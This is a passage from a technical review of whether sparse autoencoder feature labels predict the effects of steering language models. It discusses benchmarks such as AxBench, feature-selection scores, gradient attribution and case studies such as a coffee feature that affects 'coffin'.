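Adding interventions to the top photographs improved written descriptions by 1.8 points, but adding them to both top and bottom photographs didn't help. With 1,000 pairs of photographs, even the 1.8-point gain could be noise. Including the bottom photographs for contrast helped more and doesn't require any intervention. MaxAct gives the labelling model only the strongest examples, so also showing it texts that fail to activate the feature might improve its labels in some of the same ways as output evidence.

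The pictures do contain further information. When GPT-5.6 Terra saw them directly, adding interventions to the top and bottom photographs raised its score by 3.5 points. In the larger experiment, with 1,000 features for each combination of encoder and dataset, the same addition helped in seven of eight combinations, usually by one to two points. A one-sentence description seems to lose most of this information, much as summarising may have lost information from the token lists for dead features.

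The study tests only whether an explanation predicts activations, so it can't show whether intervention evidence makes labels better at predicting effects. The interventions are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues put the altered pictures back through the encoder, the feature's activation moved in the intended direction in only 64% of cases.

### A near-chance result from a forum post

An informal experiment posted on a web forum, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, had a more discouraging result. Its author labeled 40 features of Gemma 3 27B in two ways. One used the top five activating texts, as MaxAct does. The other replaced each text with a description of the model's activations at the token where the feature was strongest. A natural language autoencoder, a system from Anthropic that puts activations into words, wrote these descriptions. Both kinds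 of label scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

The forum experiment is weak evidence that activation-based labels are useless. It used the top five texts to write each label and the next ten to test it, a split that its author calls inadequate. For one feature, the top three texts were about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website, but the seventh was a note about a software fix and the eighth an article about an Indian bandit. A label about Redbubble would fail on the seventh and eighth texts even if it described the strongest activations perfectly. Paulo and colleagues, who wrote each label from 40 excerpts, found a median fuzzing score of 0.76.

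The experiment includes no steering, so its scores don't measure causal effects either. In response, the author proposed sorting features before labelling them. A feature would get its label from the words at and before its strongest activation if those are alike across texts, or from the words that follow if those are alike. Features with neither pattern would go to a stronger model or a person. Nobody has tested the scheme yet, and similar words after an activation don't prove that the feature caused them, but the scheme would at least make clear which kind of evidence each label came from.

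## Choosing features to steer by their labels

People who want to steer a model often start by searching a site such as Neuronpedia for a feature whose label names their topic. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, a label passed if it helped a judge pick the steered text out of three sets. A user also needs the steered model to bring in the topic and still answer the question. Several studies since 2025 have measured how often steering with features chosen by label achieves this, and whether other ways of choosing features work better.

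### AxBench and its steering score

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model write about a given concept. For each of four layers of Gemma 2, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. For the SAE method, they steered the feature each label belonged to, which directly tests the output claim.

The researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and used additive steering. They tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength, and scored the other five. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it incorporated the concept ($C$), how well it related to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three,

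$$\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

and it is zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency scores 1.2.

SAE features averaged 0.165, which is the average they would have if about one in seven answers succeeded with a score of 1.2 and the rest scored zero. Prompting, in which another language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, averaged 0.894 on the same concepts. Gemma could therefore write about most of the concepts that the labels named.

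A feature can score zero even when its label is right. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the same scoring on a feature labelled "China". When they turned it up and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored zero overall. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction. Some features probably failed because steering strongly enough to produce the concept also stopped the model from following the instruction.

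### Good detectors that steer badly

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept, using texts written with and without it. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Three of the other methods find a direction from these example texts. Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. A linear probe learns the direction that best separates the two kinds of text. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting and producing the concept. The methods' scores are averages over the four layers.

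| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by activation | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For the fifth row, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature whose activations best separated the example texts. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The score of 0.695 suggests that many labels poorly described even what activates the feature. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE result to the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss abstract themes. But choosing features that detect the concept well didn't help, so better input descriptions alone would probably not have improved the steering scores much.

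The linear probe uses the same direction for detection and steering. It detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAE features. So the difference between an SAE feature's encoder and decoder directions can't be the only reason that activation fails to predict causal effect.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that SAEs did badly on AxBench partly because many of the features were unsuitable for steering. They give each feature two scores, both of which use a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that VocabProj ranks highest for it.

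The input score measures whether the feature activates on the tokens in this list. For each feature, Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate it and found the most active token in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T : t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether steering makes the model produce a token from the list. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once normally and once with the feature strongly amplified, by ten times the highest activation of any feature. In each run, the researchers find the most probable next token that is on the list, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$. The score is the difference between the two runs:

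$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank makes little difference to the score because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th counts for 99.6% of its probability. The listed tokens are normally improbable on a neutral prompt, so the output score is roughly the probability of the most likely listed token under strong steering.

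A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Its input score is high because it activates on "primary" and its list consists of forms of the same word. Steering it has no clear effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A MaxAct label and a VocabProj description would probably both be about "primary" and so give the wrong idea of the steered text. TokenChange, which runs the later layers, would be more likely to find "school".

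A feature in layer 22 has the opposite scores, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of forms of "hair". At a suitable steering strength, the model continued "She saw" with a description of a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, or 6,800 in total. Most had a high input score and an output score near zero, or the reverse, and few were high on both. The paper plots this but doesn't give a percentage. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both.

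One reason for the pattern may be that a word seldom appears twice in a row. If a feature represents the current word, amplifying it should promote whatever usually comes next. The few features that score high on both measures partly fit this explanation. Amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", one for "missions" led to "statement", and one for "long" led to "term". Arad and colleagues think such features may be less suitable for steering than their output scores suggest.

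The input score counts only exact matches between tokens, so a feature's label can still be correct when its input score is low. For example, the hair feature could activate on "blonde" in "her blonde hair" and still get a label about hair from the word that follows. The rarity of features with two high scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often labels mispredict effects.

### Discarding features with low output scores

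To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues steered the features on 50 prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. Without selection, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6. Removing the roughly 60% of features with output scores below 0.01 raised the average by about 0.4. Keeping only features with scores above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve it.

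Part of this gain comes from leaving out early layers, since later layers alone averaged about 0.8. The test is also somewhat circular, because both the score and the outcome count tokens from the same list.

AxBench tests the method better because its judge checks for the concept in the label rather than the listed tokens. Arad and colleagues steered the same labelled features in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, then averaged the scores of the features above each threshold.

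| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering the features raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140.

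The unfiltered scores were already higher than the originals, which Arad and colleagues attributed to different instructions or an unstable judge. Another likely cause is that Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averaged the results, while Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose all five answers score 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, but one scores 2 for the concept and the other four score 0. The first method gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.75. The second method can never give a lower result than the first, so it is risky to compare the filtered features with the published scores for LoRA, a fine-tuning method (0.602 and 0.580), or ReFT-r1 (0.630 and 0.401).

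Filtering also drops a concept from the average if its feature has a low output score, but a user who wants that concept still has no feature for it. The other methods were scored on all 500 concepts per layer, so scoring them only on the concepts that passed the filter would make the comparison fairer.

Even so, the gain within Arad and colleagues' own run shows that the low average score on AxBench reflects the method of selection as well as the quality of SAE features. Searching by label makes every feature with a suitable label a candidate, including features like the one for "primary" that are unlikely to produce their concept at any useful strength. Labels still have some use in selection. The filter doesn't rewrite them, and the judge still checks for the concept they name, so the higher scores mean that labels predict effects better among features that reliably promote particular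 tokens.

The check is fast enough to run on a shortlist of features. It took Arad and colleagues about six seconds per feature on one graphics card, or roughly 27 hours for all 16,000 features in an SAE of that size.

### Interpretability scores across 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs to test whether choosing an SAE with better labels improves steering. The SAEs covered three models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

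An SAE's interpretability score is essentially the average detection score of its activation-based labels. Wang and colleagues tested steering with the AxBench procedure on 100 labelled features from each SAE.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. Without ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419), which means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

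The association varied a lot between groups. It was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and -0.22 among those with about 520 active features, but groups of 15 SAEs are too small to establish a precise trend.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find the features that steer well. Their criterion, Δ Token Confidence, measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. For the $k$ most probable tokens,

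$$C_k(p)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k=C_k(p_{\text{steered}})-C_k(p_{\text{normal}})$$

They used $k=1$. If the top token's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.9, $C_1$ falls from 1.20 to 0.11, a change of about -1.10. A large change in either direction makes a feature a candidate. The calculation doesn't use the label or a token list, so it measures the strength of an effect but not its content.

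| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. This figure matches the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection across the three models. For Gemma 2 2B, the gains were 146.28% and 74.87%, a gap of 71.41 points. Dividing one method's steering scores by the other's gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. The output score also did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design, although Wang and colleagues write that their criterion won for every design.

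Wang and colleagues sorted features into tiers by $|\Delta C_k|$, steered several subsets and kept the best result for each SAE. Choosing the best result can raise the score by chance, which is another reason the size of the advantage is uncertain. The two methods used subsets of the same size, but the comparison is fair only if the output score's result was also the best of several subsets.

Among features selected by Δ Token Confidence, the correlation between steering and interpretability scores fell to 0.082 (95% interval -0.056 to 0.224), meaning the two scores ranked about 54% of pairs of SAEs in the same order. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability can't predict which SAEs contain the best features for steering. But the interpretability score still describes the whole SAE, while the steering score now covers only a few selected features, whose labels could be much better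 or worse than average. The result is a reason not to choose an SAE by its average interpretability score, but it can't show whether an individual feature with a well-fitting label is more likely to steer well.

### Labels from tagged forum posts

In a May 2026 paper, Jørgensen and Hansen partially rebut AxBench. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activations match a tag. They did not use a language model to write labels.

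A feature predicts a tag for a post if it is active on more than some fraction of the post's tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen tried fractions from 5% to 95% and kept the best match, scored by

$$F_1^c=\frac{2TP}{2TP+w\,FP+FN}, \qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count correct predictions, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, so for a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. A feature therefore needs to be active mainly on posts with that tag. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

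On Gemma 2 9B, steering these features scored close to LoRA on several forums but still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, possibly because one-word topics are easier to write about. But on the concept rating alone, steering came close to prompting, whereas it had been well behind with random Neuronpedia labels. The tags therefore predicted the features' effects much better than the usual labels did. The method also worked in layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to tune it.

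Removing the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference. This is the best evidence so far that activation data can identify features that produce their labelled concept. It seems to contradict the AxBench result, where choosing features by activation did not help, but the methods differed. Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list, even if none fitted well, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the 50 best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen also used real posts about a topic, which may test a feature better than short answers written by a language model. They required a feature to be active on many of a post's tokens, which should favour features for a topic over features for a single word.

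The improvement came partly from better labels and partly from selecting features that were easier to steer. When Jørgensen and Hansen put Neuronpedia's labels back on the selected features, these still steered better than random features, even without the output score. Wu and colleagues had already chosen a strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe tuning the strength for each feature as another change from it.

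Some of the new labels are still imprecise. Steering a feature labeled "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", and steering one labeled "cavalry" turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. The judge scored both answers 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen treat these scores as failures of the judge, but a user who expected text about cavalry would also have been disappointed.

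The procedure didn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well using Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs, and the reason is unclear. On Gemma, the researchers had clamped features to values between 100 and 575. If they kept that range for Llama, it may have been too high, because the next study steered Llama Scope features with coefficients of 20 or less.

### The coffee feature that suppresses coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's feature steering with Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama Scope SAEs. Some features behaved as their labels suggested. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

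A feature in layer 29 has almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral, which ended with "lowered the". The normal model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model used words such as "casket". Someone who suppressed this feature to stop a model from mentioning coffee could change how it writes about funerals.

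The feature's activation and effect match here, since both involve "coff". The label is wrong about both, probably because most of the strongest examples happened to be about coffee. Checking the promoted tokens might not have corrected the label either, if they also looked like parts of "coffee". Testing the feature on texts that contain "coffin" would have exposed the mistake without any steering.

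A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" activates on "Racing Pigeon", so the label is at least partly right about the input. But when Ronge and colleagues amplified the feature and asked the model for an example of a bird, it named the American robin at all three strengths they tried.

Labels were also a poor way to choose between similar features. More than 150 features across the model's 32 layers have labels that mention coffee. Three share the label "references to coffee" but activate on different words and have different effects. For five coffee features in layer 18, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label and checked which feature responded most strongly to them. The intended feature came first for two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance.

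A correct label can seem wrong to a user who steers too weakly. Steering with a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at a coefficient of 2.

Ronge and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate problems and used a fixed random seed, so we can't tell from these examples how common such features are. Their advice on layers also conflicts with Arad and colleagues' results. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle of the model and had little influence in later layers, whereas Arad and colleagues found that Gemma's features with high output scores were mostly in the last third. The two studies used different models and also set steering strength differently. Arad and colleagues scaled each intervention to the size of the activations in that layer, while Ronge and colleagues used plain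 coefficients. They noticed that the coffee features' activations grow in deeper layers, so the same coefficient may have been too weak there.

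## Why activation data do not determine the effect of an intervention

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that a record of a model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can be compatible with any effect of editing a feature. A better labelling model should fix labels that mispredict effects because excerpts were misread, but it can't fix this problem. The paper also measures how far some common ways of finding features miss the real effects. It studies statistics such as correlations rather than written labels, so it applies to labels only in part.

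### Estimating an effect from gradients

For a single prompt, let $H$ be the list of numbers that make up the model's activations at the SAE's layer. The rest of the model turns $H$ into an output $F(H)$, which in Guo and colleagues' experiments is the log-probability of the correct answer, such as the name of a capital city. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to $H$. For steering, the edit is a fixed multiple of the feature's decoder direction. For ablation, the edit depends on the prompt, because there is more to remove where the feature is more active.

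The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives a sensitivity for each number in the list, which is the change in $F$ per unit when that number alone moves by a tiny amount. The intervention attribution combines the two:

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

The estimate is the sum of each number in the edit times its sensitivity, averaged over prompts. For example, if an edit raises one number by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.2, and their sensitivities on one prompt are 3 and 1, the estimate for that prompt is $0.1\times 3-0.2\times 1=0.1$. A single backward pass through the model, which is also used in training, gives all the sensitivities for a prompt.

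The estimate treats $F$ as linear over the whole edit, so it should be accurate for small edits but can be badly wrong for large ones.

### Two numbers that always move together

Suppose $H$ contains only two numbers, and they are equal on every natural prompt, so $H=(X,X)$, where $X$ varies from prompt to prompt. The output is the second number, $F(x_1,x_2)=x_2$.

An analyst who doesn't know $F$ fits a line that predicts the output from the first number. The line has a slope of 1 because the output is higher by 1 whenever the first number is. The analyst therefore predicts that raising the first number by 1 will raise the output by 1. But the output doesn't change, because $F$ doesn't depend on the first number.

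More prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. For any number $t$, consider the function

$$G_t(x_1,x_2)=x_2+t\,(x_1-x_2)$$

On natural prompts the bracket is zero, so $G_t$ gives the same outputs as $F$. But raising the first number by 1 changes $G_t$ by $t$. The same data therefore fit models in which the effect is 0, 1, or -50.

Guo and colleagues prove the general version. If the average edit points even partly in a direction along which the natural activations never vary, someone could add a term like $t(x_1-x_2)$ to the model without changing any recorded activation or output. Every score computed from the recorded data would stay the same, but the effect of the edit could take any value. Gradients avoid this problem because they are computed from the model rather than from the recorded data.

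Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so the differences within a group spanned at most ten directions in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584-dimensional activation space. Over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions.

That figure mostly reflects the small groups. Guo and colleagues point out that the wider population of prompts may vary in many more directions. For example, activations probably vary at least slightly in every direction over the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues recorded, and in that case this proof does not show that the effect is completely undetermined. But if two features nearly always activate together, any estimate of their separate effects would depend on the few texts where they differ.

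### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

Even when the data cover every direction, a probe can mispredict an intervention. Guo and colleagues fit a line from the feature's strength at the last token of the prompt to the output. The slope of this line is the probe coefficient, $\beta$. Multiplying it by the average size of the edit gives the probe's predicted change, $\rho$. They show that the gap between this prediction and the attribution is always the sum of three terms:

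$$\rho-\alpha=s+c-e$$

The term $s$ is there because the output may not be a linear function of the activation. If an activation $x$ is equally often -1 and 1, and $F=x^3$, the line through the two points has a slope of 1. The curve has a slope of 3 at both points, so a small change to the activation has three times the effect that the line predicts.

The term $c$ comes from everything else that changes when the feature does. It accounts for the whole gap in the example with $(X,X)$. In a language model, the other changes could be in correlated features or in the same feature at an earlier token.

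The term $e$ matters for ablation, where the edit is larger on some prompts than on others. If the model is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity gives the wrong answer. Suppose the activation is equally often 0 and 2, and $F=x^2/4$. Ablation changes nothing when the activation is 0 and subtracts 2 when it is 2, where the sensitivity is 1. The attribution is the average of 0 and -2, which is -1. The probe has a slope of 1/2 and the average edit is -1, so the probe predicts -1/2.

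In this last example, though, the probe correctly predicts the effect of fully removing the activation. Removal changes $F$ from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the rest, an average change of -1/2. The attribution is twice the actual effect because the curve flattens as the activation falls. A disagreement between the probe and the attribution is therefore evidence against the probe only if the attribution predicts the effects of interventions well, which Guo and colleagues tested separately.

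### Measurements on four models

Guo and colleagues studied four models, with one SAE in each, on eleven tasks, including capitals, birthplaces, antonyms and two-digit subtraction. They selected features with FDFI, a statistic that scores a feature's importance from activations and outputs while allowing for correlations between features. They used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 others for measurement. The table gives the attribution as a share of the probe coefficient, then how often each method correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output.

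| Model | Feature-task pairs | Attribution / probe coefficient (median) | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The ratios in the third column probably exaggerate the gap, because a slope fitted to a handful of prompts is noisy and noise tends to inflate its magnitude. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the true coefficient equals the attribution, and noise alone lowered the median ratio to about 7% for Gemma 2 9B and 23% for GPT-2. For every model, the measured ratio was lower than in all 20,000 simulations, so noise does not explain the whole gap. When individual pairs were tested, only 227 of 756 showed a detectable gap.

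Random guessing would get the sign right half the time, but the probe can also predict no change, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong answer. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe entirely missed a noticeable attribution in about three in ten pairs, nearly always for this reason.

Probes that read an average over all the prompt's tokens almost never predicted zero. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution in 34% to 54% of cases on average, which is not much better than chance. In Llama the figure was about 16%, but Llama has so few pairs that one pair changes a percentage by more than four points.

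Attribution also helped to choose features. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features per task by each of several rules, then ablated each set on prompts they had not used to select features by attribution. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than those chosen by correlation or by the probe coefficient. They changed it more than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 combinations, but the interval for the average advantage included zero, and FDFI did better on average in Gemma 2 2B. A statistic that uses no gradients may therefore sometimes do about as well. The comparison gives a higher score for any large change in the answer's probability, whether or not a user would want it.

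### A top-ranked feature with almost no effect

Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI ranked feature 102779 first among the 39 features it selected for naming a country's language. Ablating this feature raised the probability to 35.3%, while ablating feature 99439, which FDFI ranked 23rd, raised it to 40.3%.

The first ablation changed the activations four times as much as the second but had a much smaller effect, so the size of the edit predicted the effect no better than the ranking did. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 in standardised units, close to the measured changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

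Removing feature 99439 made the right answer more likely, so on this prompt the feature had made that answer less likely. Anyone who removed it to stop the model from giving the answer would have got the opposite result.

The effect was smaller on the two other prompts in the example. Ablating feature 99439 raised "Arabic" from 44.8% to 46.2% for Lebanon, and "Italian" from 62.2% to 62.9% for Italy. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to have beaten FDFI, and only this task in this model qualified. The example shows that a highly ranked feature can have a tiny effect, but not how common this is.

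### Where the gradient stops working

In a separate test, the attribution matched the effect of very small steering pushes almost perfectly in all 380 feature-task pairs. This is weak evidence that attribution predicts the effect of steering in practice, because the pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and nearly any smooth function is close to linear over such a short distance.

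A more realistic test adds a feature's highest observed activation to the existing activation. For the features that FDFI selected, the attribution predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 95% to 98% of pairs, and the probe did so in 65% to 83%. The size of the effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution in 4% to 24% of pairs. Guo and colleagues averaged the effects of pushing a feature up and pushing it down, so a feature could look well predicted even if the two effects were very different.

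At five times the highest activation, the attribution was off by more than half in 65% to 74% of pairs, though it was still closer than the probe in nearly all of them. It ranked the most responsive feature first in only five of the 28 combinations, compared with 16 at one times the highest activation and about three expected by chance.

People often steer hard enough for this to matter. For example, Arad and colleagues' output score uses an amplification of ten times the highest activation. Gradients can shortlist features with little compute, but those features still need testing at the strength the user intends to apply.

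### Does the limit apply to written labels?

MaxAct uses less information in one respect than the statistics that Guo and colleagues studied. A correlation uses the model's output probabilities, whereas the labelling model receives only excerpts and activations. Suppose two models had identical activations on every excerpt, but their later layers used the feature differently. The labelling model would write the same label for both. If the effects differed enough, that label could correctly describe the feature's effect on the output for at most one of them, however capable the labelling model is.

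But unlike a correlation, a labelling model also encodes a great deal about language. The proof treats every function like $G_t$ as equally possible, including many that training would be unlikely to produce. Someone who knows how language models usually behave can rule out some of these. For example, a feature that activates on "circle" in "circle back" is more likely to promote "back" than to promote a random word. The excerpts can also include the words that came next, which are clues to the output of the model containing the feature because that model was trained to predict such words.

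These guesses are sometimes good. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, MaxAct labels correctly identified the steered text for 72% of residual-stream features in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 33% expected by chance. Huang and colleagues used token-activation correlation, which relies only on activations, to find groups of neurons whose values changed the model's answers. Both results are consistent with the proof, which shows that the data alone can't guarantee a correct prediction but doesn't establish how often predictions are correct.

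Knowledge of language helps least in cases like $(X,X)$. If two features activate on the same tokens with the same strength, the labelling model gets the same evidence for both, and nothing in that evidence supports giving them different labels. Yet later layers might use only one of them. An intervention or a gradient could reveal this difference, but more excerpts would not help because the two features' activations would still be identical.

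The measurements apply less well to labels than the argument does. Guo and colleagues predicted the size and sign of a change in one answer's log-probability, while a label such as "mentions of coffee" gives a topic but no size. The finding that attribution is about 3% of the probe coefficient therefore has no equivalent for labels. The signs are more relevant, since a user who steers by label assumes that amplifying the feature promotes its topic.

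### Features whose effect changes with the context

Attribution averages a feature's effect over prompts, and the average can be misleading if the effect varies between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures this variation using Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) for three types of SAE (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK) in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

For each feature, the experiment used up to 64 prompts on which the feature was active. It ran the model twice on each prompt from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, once with the feature in place and once with it set to zero. The difference between the two sets of logits is a vector of changes across the whole vocabulary. Ablation always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, so if the vectors for the same feature point in different directions on different prompts, the difference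 arises in the later layers.

The researchers scaled every arrow to length 1, writing $v_i$ for the arrow from prompt $i$, and measured how well the $n$ arrows agree:

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k$$

$C$ is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles to each other. The researchers classify features with a high $C$ as having one consistent direction. For the other features, they tested whether the arrows lie along one line but point both ways, form a few separate bundles, or fit within a small number of dimensions. Arrows with none of these patterns are diffuse. Some features did not meet the criteria for any class, and the researchers call these undefined.

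The features studied fall into two groups. Features in the first group help the model recall which country a city is in. Features in the second are active on at least 90% of the prompts in a task that depends on the prompt's own content, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase or translating a word into the language the prompt specifies. The table gives the share of features in each class.

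| Class | Country features, ReLU | Country features, TopK | Country features, Matryoshka | Prompt-task features, all three SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| A few dimensions | 13.9% | 36.1% | 30.1% | 1.3% |
| Other simple patterns | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |
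| Number of features | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 country features had one consistent direction, as did three of the 239 prompt-task features. But undefined features make up a large part of every column, and the researchers don't claim that these features have inconsistent effects. The table also leaves out 8,750 country features with fewer than eight usable prompts. The percentages describe features chosen for a few tasks in one layer of one model, and results could differ in other layers.

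An inconsistent effect can still be important. In a task where certain words in a prompt determine its label, the researchers looked for TopK features that were active on nearly every prompt and found nine. Ablating all nine together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. So activations were enough to find features that mattered, even though few of the prompt-task features had a single direction of effect.

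Such features are a problem for output-based descriptions as well as for activation-based labels. VocabProj produces one list of tokens per feature, whatever the prompt. TokenChange averages a feature's effect on each token over prompts. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word, and on each of 20 prompts it raises the logit of a different word by 2. The average rise for each word is only 0.1, and the feature's incidental effects on other tokens could easily hide a rise that small. The resulting list would look like unrelated words.

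A description of the operation, such as "copies an earlier word", would be more accurate, but a user still couldn't predict from it which words steering will promote. If a feature's effects follow no rule, an accurate description would have to list them prompt by prompt.

FEGA sets a stricter standard than Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict. In the output test, the best descriptions identified the steered text for about half of the residual-stream features in the same model, but a judge only had to recognise a shared theme. FEGA compares changes over the whole vocabulary, so two ablations could both make "France" less likely and still have overall effects in different directions because of thousands of smaller changes. FEGA also removes features at their natural strength, while strong steering can promote the same words whatever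 the prompt. Therefore, far more features probably have a describable effect than have one consistent direction.

### Sentiment in GPT-2 and steering a car

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested another way of ranking features, SHAP, which divides a model's prediction into contributions from each input. They trained probes on SAE features of GPT-2 Small to tell positive from negative film reviews, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probes' predictions. Then they steered 116 features one at a time and recorded how the logit of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful".

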